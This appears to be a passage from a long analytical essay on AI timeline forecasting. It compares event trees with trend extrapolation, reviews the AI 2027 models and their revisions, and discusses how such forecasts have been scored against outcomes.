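A driver that nobody can quantify may therefore still have a bounded effect on the forecast, though how tight the bound is depends on the deadline. For the end of 2027, the firm might put the chance of crossing at 0.02 if the trend continues, 0.85 if it accelerates and zero if it slows. Suppose the forecaster keeps the chance of a slowdown at 20% but can't say where between 5% and 60% the chance of acceleration lies. The overall chance of crossing by the end of 2028 is then between 71% and 80%, which is good enough for most purposes. For the end of 2027, it is between 6% and 51%, which is nearly useless. More data on the old trend wouldn't narrow that range, so the firm should look for evidence of acceleration instead.

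The bound also depends on what each regime contains. The 0.30 chance of crossing under a slowdown could be the average of a 0.60 chance under a mild slowdown and no chance under a ban. If the extra 15 points all belong to the ban, the total falls by 12 points instead of 7.5. Splitting a regime that covers such different events is safer.

### The two models behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which companies develop a "superhuman coder" in 2027. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its compute. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when it would arrive, using two models that combine trends and events. Both models assume no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown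 and no serious supply chain disruption, so they cover one branch of a larger event tree.

The simpler model extends METR's time horizons at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic estimated six weeks. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and adjusts for unreleased models and for AI's help with research.

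The forecasters also assigned probabilities to three shapes of curve. Lifland gave 45% to a steady exponential, 45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% longer. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. Both forecasters set these regime weights by judgement.

On the superexponential curve, if the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

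T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 10 × T, which is 45 months here. The table applies both main curves to the two thresholds, before the adjustments.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
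| A million years of work | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

Using Lifland's threshold instead of Jurkovic's delays the forecast date by more than two years on the steady curve but by only eight months on the other curve, which reaches any threshold, however high, by about the end of 2028.

In a June 2025 critique, the physicist and blogger titotal argued that the forecasters had given thin reasons for this curve and that, when run backwards, it didn't match METR's past measurements. titotal also fitted two other curves to those measurements, both about equally good. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A close fit to a dozen points therefore isn't enough to decide how much weight each curve deserves.

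The second model adds a list of gaps between a tidy test and real work at an AI company. It begins when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research. Lifland and Jurkovic define saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. The model then estimates how long AI would take to cross each gap. AI has to cross the gaps in order, so this part is an event tree with waiting times. The table gives median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of progress. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

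| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The estimates differ most on feedback, where FutureSearch's is six times Jurkovic's. Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for time horizons and costs than for the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously.

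The start date also came from ranges that the forecasters chose themselves, not directly from a fitted trend. A curve through past RE-Bench scores pointed to saturation in 2026, but Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal complained that the curve therefore had almost no effect on the result.

Lifland's median was 2027 under the first model and 2028 under the second. His overall median was 2030, because he allowed for errors in the models and for outside influences such as geopolitics. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033.

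### The reply to the critique

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of the criticisms, including problems with how the second model joined its parts. The most important was a coding error in calculating how much AI speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the speedup halfway should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this moved the median nine months later. The group made all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of its own, without using any new evidence about AI. Together, these moved the first model's median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

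The group now thinks 45% was too little weight to give superexponential growth, for two reasons. First, an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Second, long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

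Both arguments are reasonable, and they support a curve that steepens eventually. But the date depends on how much the curve steepens and when, and the arguments don't show that it steepens by 10% per doubling or that it starts to steepen before AI reaches the threshold.

titotal would prefer people to make plans that work whatever the timeline. The AI Futures Project agrees, but thinks such plans have to cover short timelines too, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. A model also lets an outsider find the error, as titotal did.

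### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, replaced both models with a single simulation in three stages:

1. **Coding.** The simulation extends METR's trend to the horizon at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder. Slower growth in compute or staff bends the trend down. AI's help with research bends it up, and so do later doublings if they are easier.
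2. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage, which ends with a superhuman AI researcher, is shorter if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, and longer if experiments have to wait for compute.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI now does all the research, and the simulation works out whether each further advance comes faster or slower than the last. With Lifland's median settings, and counting only gains in research taste, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of runs the doublings get shorter instead.

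The simulation runs many times, drawing its settings from ranges that each forecaster chooses. Each run acts as its own small regime, so this method covers far more combinations than a three-row table can. However, nobody sets the weight on "progress accelerates" directly, so a reader has to work it out from the share of runs in which it happens.

With Lifland's median settings and a superexponential curve, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's January 2027. Roughly two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding. One came from slower growth in compute and staff, one from counting the compute that experiments need, and one from new estimates of other settings. Most of the change therefore came from how the group modelled progress rather than from new observations.

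Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, replaced his superexponential trend with a steady exponential one, which moved his forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. When he used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the forecast moved back to 2030. He also wondered whether to include a chance each year that a new method changes the slope, which would put an event tree inside the regression. If that chance were 20% a year, the slope would have a 36% chance of changing within two years.

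### Eleven months of revisions

The group's overall medians then moved steadily earlier. The milestone in the last two rows is harder than the one in the first two, so the medians for a single fixed milestone would have moved even more.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
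| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the April change came partly from new models and METR's revised test. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that cut alone moves the forecast about six months earlier, and it reflects a new guess about the threshold rather than measured progress towards it.

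In August the AI Futures Project added two more methods of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

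Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and mixed their results. These weights reflect how much the forecaster trusts each method, unlike regime weights, which reflect how likely each future is. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same person had guessed the settings for all three methods, which also feed into the same simulation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be. The group acknowledged that it might have chosen settings that confirmed its existing views.

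The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier updates had been unclear about this, and some forecasters had assumed the opposite of what the group's documentation said. The same condition applies to the November forecasts, which gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. For a reader who gives a 20% chance to a slowdown that would prevent that, the range falls to 28–52%.

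### The 4% that happened

METR's report on Anthropic caused the November revision. The report found that progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed most of the change to AI. The group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues report, the simulation had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

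In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought faster progress was plausible but unlikely. He expected a slowdown within a year or two because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. The low weight of 4% therefore matched his stated reasoning, although he didn't choose it himself.

A weight this small is hard to recover from. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

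A probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24. To raise it to 50%, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely in a world with a speed-up of at least 1.7 as in a world without one. Starting from 25%, it would only have to be three times as likely. METR itself said that the total speed-up could be as low as 1.3, so a factor of 24 seems high. Forecasters who now think the speed-up is real must either consider the evidence exceptionally strong or have decided that 4% was too low. The second seems at least partly true of the group, which went on to look for reasons why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

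It also kept using the model but discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave a later date, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the runs that meet both conditions. This filtering is a correct use of conditional probability if the model's structure is right. But under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 had reached such a speed-up, so the result relies on unlikely runs from a model whose typical runs had just proved wrong. Simpler extrapolations that leave out further acceleration gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and these are probably a safer guide.

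A single report can also change more than one part of a tree. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI fully automates AI research from the chance that progress then keeps accelerating to superintelligence. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence for an earlier date and moderate evidence for the acceleration. A forecaster who changes only the date would leave the chance of acceleration too low.

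Some errors affect every branch. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's scale makes AI look much more capable than it is at messy real work, and that AI 2027 and similar forecasts share this weakness. If so, the "continues" and "accelerates" branches both give dates that are too early, and shifting probability between them won't correct this.

Keeping a larger minimum weight on each regime does little harm when the regime turns out not to matter. Suppose the accounting firm had given acceleration 4% and continuation 76%. Raising acceleration to 10% and lowering continuation to 70% would add one percentage point to its forecast for the end of 2028 and five to its forecast for the end of 2027. Evidence ten times as likely under acceleration as otherwise would then raise the weight on acceleration to 53%, compared with 29% if it had started at 4%.

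## How the forecasts have turned out

A model isn't necessarily wrong when an event it gave a 4% chance happens, as with METR's finding about Anthropic. One in 25 such events should happen. Judging a method requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. No published study appears to have scored event trees and trend regressions on the same AI thresholds. Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks resolved forecasts and independent validation of its influential models. The closest evidence comes from judgement-based forecasts, reviews of AI 2027, the first years of the 2043 tree, and a comparison of methods in energy research.

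### Scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two usual scores are

Brier score = (p − x)²

logarithmic score = ln(probability given to what happened).

A perfect forecast has a Brier score and a logarithmic score of zero. The worst Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit. Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The table gives scores for the accounting firm's two forecasts for the end of 2029, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast for 2043, and the lowest probability given by a judge in their contest.

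| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Log if it happens | Log if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's tree, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Firm's regression, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 2043 tree, 0.4% | 0.99 | 0.00 | −5.52 | −0.00 |
| Lowest judge, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes one very small probability from another. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.4% scores 0.99 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.98. The logarithmic score separates these forecasts more, at −5.5 and −4.6, so it is better for long trees. Some published results use a rescaled Brier score, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the rescaling leaves all rankings unchanged.

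The simplest check on date forecasts is coverage. About 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the actual date. If only five out of ten do, the forecaster is probably overconfident, since good intervals would contain five or fewer of the dates about 3% of the time, assuming the ten outcomes are independent. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past expert forecasts often find this kind of overconfidence.

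Coverage alone rewards uselessly wide intervals, so a score should also charge for width. For an 80% interval, the standard formula is

interval score = width + 10 × distance by which the interval missed.

The firm's interval runs from March 2028 to March 2029, a width of 12 months. If AI reaches the threshold in June 2029, the interval misses by three months and scores 42, which is its width of 12 plus a penalty of 30 for the miss. Lower scores are better, so an interval twice as wide that contained the date would do better, scoring 24.

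When the final event is decades away, forecasters can score the nodes that have already resolved. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the difficulty as slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes. The logarithmic score suits trees here too, because the scores of the nodes along a path add up to the score of the whole path. In the firm's original tree,

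ln 0.8 + ln 0.7 + ln 0.9 = −0.22 − 0.36 − 0.11 = −0.69 = ln 0.504.

If developers get enough chips in 2027, the firm can score that node then. If they don't, the firm records a score of ln 0.2 and stops, because the later probabilities were conditional on developers having enough chips.

Scoring forecasts early can exaggerate how often they underestimated AI. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten January predictions about the limits of AI that year. One, held with 80% confidence, was that AI would not play Pokémon or a similarly hard game as well as a typical ten-year-old. By August it already seemed false, because Claude Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. A prediction that AI won't do something by the end of the year can be proved wrong in any month but confirmed only when the year ends, so failures show up first in an August review. Similarly, scoring only the thresholds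 AI has already reached overstates how often forecasts were too late.

### Forecasts made by judgement

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned AI performance: MATH (competition problems), MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the date of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

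| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each percentage as a single forecast, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Someone who had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

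The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so their errors on AI didn't come from a general pessimism about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

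Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

This tournament is the closest thing to a direct comparison of judgement and trends that includes AI, and the trends did at least as well as the judgement. But many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple algorithms. A forecast of no change would have been wrong on all four AI outcomes, so its good overall result must have come from other questions. The tournament also tested people's judgement in general, not event trees.

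An earlier set of forecasts was also too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI scores on MATH and MMLU, and a year later the actual scores on both were higher than forecast.

More recent forecasts have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. A forecaster who responded to the 2022 tournament by moving every AI forecast earlier would have done worse on the benchmark and better on revenue. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a standing panel of experts on AI, which should make such comparisons possible over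 several years.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 describes one path in detail, with dates and quantities but without a probability for each claim, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Reviewers instead ask how fast the world is moving along the path. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's publishers put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. These were some of the results:

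| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The 65% depends on how the reviewers averaged the results. They averaged first within categories such as compute and revenue, then across the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. They did this to keep compute from dominating the grade, since seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which had mostly kept pace with the forecast. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

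Results on single measures also depend on which figures are used. METR's time horizons at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the scenario's timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. A forum review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, gives Claude Opus 4.1's score on SWE-Bench Verified in August 2025 as 80%, while the group used 74.5%. The scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%, so the actual gain was about three-fifths of the predicted gain by the first figure and about a fifth by the second. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so even perfect predictions for August, only a few months later, would have been weak evidence about its predictions for 2027.

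Changing a baseline after a forecast is made can affect how accurate the forecast appears as much as the outcome does. The measure that lagged furthest was the factor by which AI speeds up software research, at about 17% of the predicted pace. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the figure was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the level of this speed-up, not its rate of growth.

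In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may have come from the group no longer grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-Bench miss, and the compute predictions for late 2025. The update also found that the scenario was roughly right about how far Chinese models would trail American ones. But the scenario wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026 and that the leading American company would be secure against criminal hacking groups. Its largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, though the group suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this.

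Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right about Anthropic, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario by November. In February, a closely related quantity had been the furthest behind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions that followed, but he worried that some people were overreacting and thought people should have made many of the revisions months earlier.

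Outside reviewers have counted how many predictions held up instead of measuring the pace of progress. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a forum post from around April 2026, follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. It classifies 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as only emerging and nine as not yet testable. The 27 make up 51% of all the predictions, but 87% of the 31 that had a clear verdict. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before the scenario expected a model to have that ability, in early 2027.

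*Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) is a similar review of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027 largely by extending trends. The reviewer graded three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that openly released models would fade, was a judgement about companies rather than an extrapolated trend. The reviewer also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the grading standard later.

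### The 2043 tree so far

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their forecast in 2023, and its deadline is still 16 years away. Evidence up to December 2026 is more relevant to some of its nodes than to others.

| Node | 2023 estimate | Evidence since then | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | Olympiad gold, and software tasks that take people a day or more | Up |
| Learning speed | 40% | Models handle some unfamiliar tasks without special training | Slightly up |
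| Running costs | 16% | Chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year | Little change from hardware |
| Robots | 60% | Software benchmarks don't test them | Unclear |
| Chips and power | 46% | Computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5× a year | Slightly up |
| Regulation | 70% | The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days | Slightly down |
| AI-caused delay | 90% | Anthropic postponed a training run to improve security and alignment | Slightly down, if it counts |
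| War, pandemics, depression | 70%, 90%, 95% | None has derailed AI so far | Slightly up |

The directions are judgements, and none of these nodes has resolved. The algorithm node, for instance, requires AI that can learn nearly any human task, including physical ones.

The tree's hardware forecast has held up well. A gain of 30% a year for 15 years comes to about 50-fold, between the tenfold and hundredfold improvements that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered most likely. Evidence that AI needs much less computing than a brain could change the probability at the running-cost node more. AI's success at programming and mathematics suggests this, but those are the tasks on which it is strongest.

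The evidence on regulation is mixed. Governments did act once AI became more capable, as predicted, but the node fails only if regulation delays AGI past 2043, and a 19-day withdrawal is far too short to do that. More government action could follow. The essay in which Amodei announced Anthropic's delay also sets out what AI legislation should contain, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Voluntary steps like the delay don't clearly count as either regulation or AI-caused delay, so whoever scores the tree in 2043 will have to decide how to classify them.

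Time that passes without a disaster slightly raises the probabilities at the last three nodes. If the risk were spread evenly over the whole period, getting through the first three and a half years would raise them to about 75%, 92% and 96%, and would raise the tree's overall probability from 0.40% to 0.44%. The actual increase is probably smaller, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war to become more likely as AGI approaches.

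A reader impressed by recent progress might raise the algorithm node to 95% and the learning node to 70%. With the other nodes unchanged, the total becomes 1.1%, just above the limit in the paper's title. It stays that low because the nodes for running costs, robots and chips have a combined probability of only 4%. Anyone who thinks events by 2026 have refuted the tree must therefore also reject those estimates or deny that the nodes are separate requirements.

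The final outcome will be much stronger evidence if transformative AGI arrives by 2043 than if it doesn't. Its arrival would favour the judge's 10% forecast over the tree's 0.4% by a factor of 25, while its absence would favour the tree by a factor of only 0.996 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1.

Track records on short-term questions are little help in judging long-term forecasts. Sanders lists among his credentials about $4,200 won in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, evidently the one described above. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on that tournament's short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks.

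### A comparison from energy research

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert judgement with fitted trends for six energy technologies that had both past expert forecasts and actual cost data. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which researchers interview or survey specialists to get a range of probable costs. The model forecasts used only data up to the same years as the expert forecasts. The study then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

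CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* describes four model-based methods. Some predicted costs from time alone, as Moore's law does, and others used experience curves based on cumulative installed capacity.

Overall, the models' ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer. In Meng and colleagues' 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

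But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. According to the study, this happened because policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither the experts nor the past data captured. AI progress has similarly sped up and outpaced Kwa and colleagues' original trend line. A fitted trend can outperform experts and still underestimate progress if the trend changes.

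The analogy with event trees is loose because the energy experts estimated costs directly instead of multiplying conditional probabilities. The study therefore can't show whether using an event tree would have improved their forecasts. Also, a cost forecast for a fixed year can be checked once that year has passed, whereas AI may never reach the capability threshold whose date is being forecast.

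Later work suggests a better use for experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rated how complex each technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, rather than predicting costs. The researchers then used data on past technologies with similar traits to estimate how fast costs would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. An AI forecaster could likewise ask specialists about a task's traits, such as whether it gives clear feedback, and use measured trends on similar tasks to estimate how fast AI will improve at it.

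### Why the AI record can't rank the methods

The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament are evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did, but the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the outcomes were. If they were fully independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities makes the outcomes 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. However, all four depended on language models improving quickly. If one surge in progress explains them all, they amount to little more than a single observation, which favours the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four.

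When n outcomes have an average correlation of r, a common approximation is

effective number of outcomes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between the predictions, the 15 graded predictions in AI 2027 carry as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Adding more benchmarks would barely help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would carry no more information than two independent predictions.

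Telling similar forecasts apart takes far more evidence than this. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one method gives it 70% while another gives it 60%. The better method's lead in logarithmic score would reach twice its standard error after about 350 independent events. If the methods disagree as much as the accounting firm's employees did, with one giving 50% and the other 90%, 13 to 19 events are enough, depending on which method is right. A test should therefore concentrate on thresholds where trees and trends give very different answers.

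Backtests can't easily replace such a test. A researcher can leave data from after 2022 out of a regression, but anyone who builds an event tree today as if it were 2022 already knows which steps succeeded. Hindsight also helped Epoch AI's two-line curve in its backtest. The failure of Ge and colleagues' S-curve is cleaner evidence because the results came after the forecast, but it counts only against that curve, not against trend regression in general.

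A fair test would have to look forward, along these lines:

1. Choose thresholds in fields with different drivers, such as bookkeeping, laboratory chemistry, warehouse robots and legal research, and fix the scoring rules before anyone forecasts.
2. Assign forecasters to the methods at random, with several people on each and the same evidence for everyone. Otherwise the test might only show that better forecasters prefer one method.
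3. Ask everyone for probabilities at the same deadlines, for example one, two, four and eight years ahead. This gives a score at each deadline even if AI never reaches the threshold.
4. Include a forecast of no change, a direct estimate without a tree, and a combination of tree and trend.
5. Require an unconditional probability that includes the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Otherwise nobody can score the forecast if governments intervene.
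6. When judging whether one method's lead is due to chance, count thresholds that depend on the same models as one group.
7. Repeat the test with new forecasts every year or two, because a single surge or slowdown in AI could favour the same method on every threshold at once.
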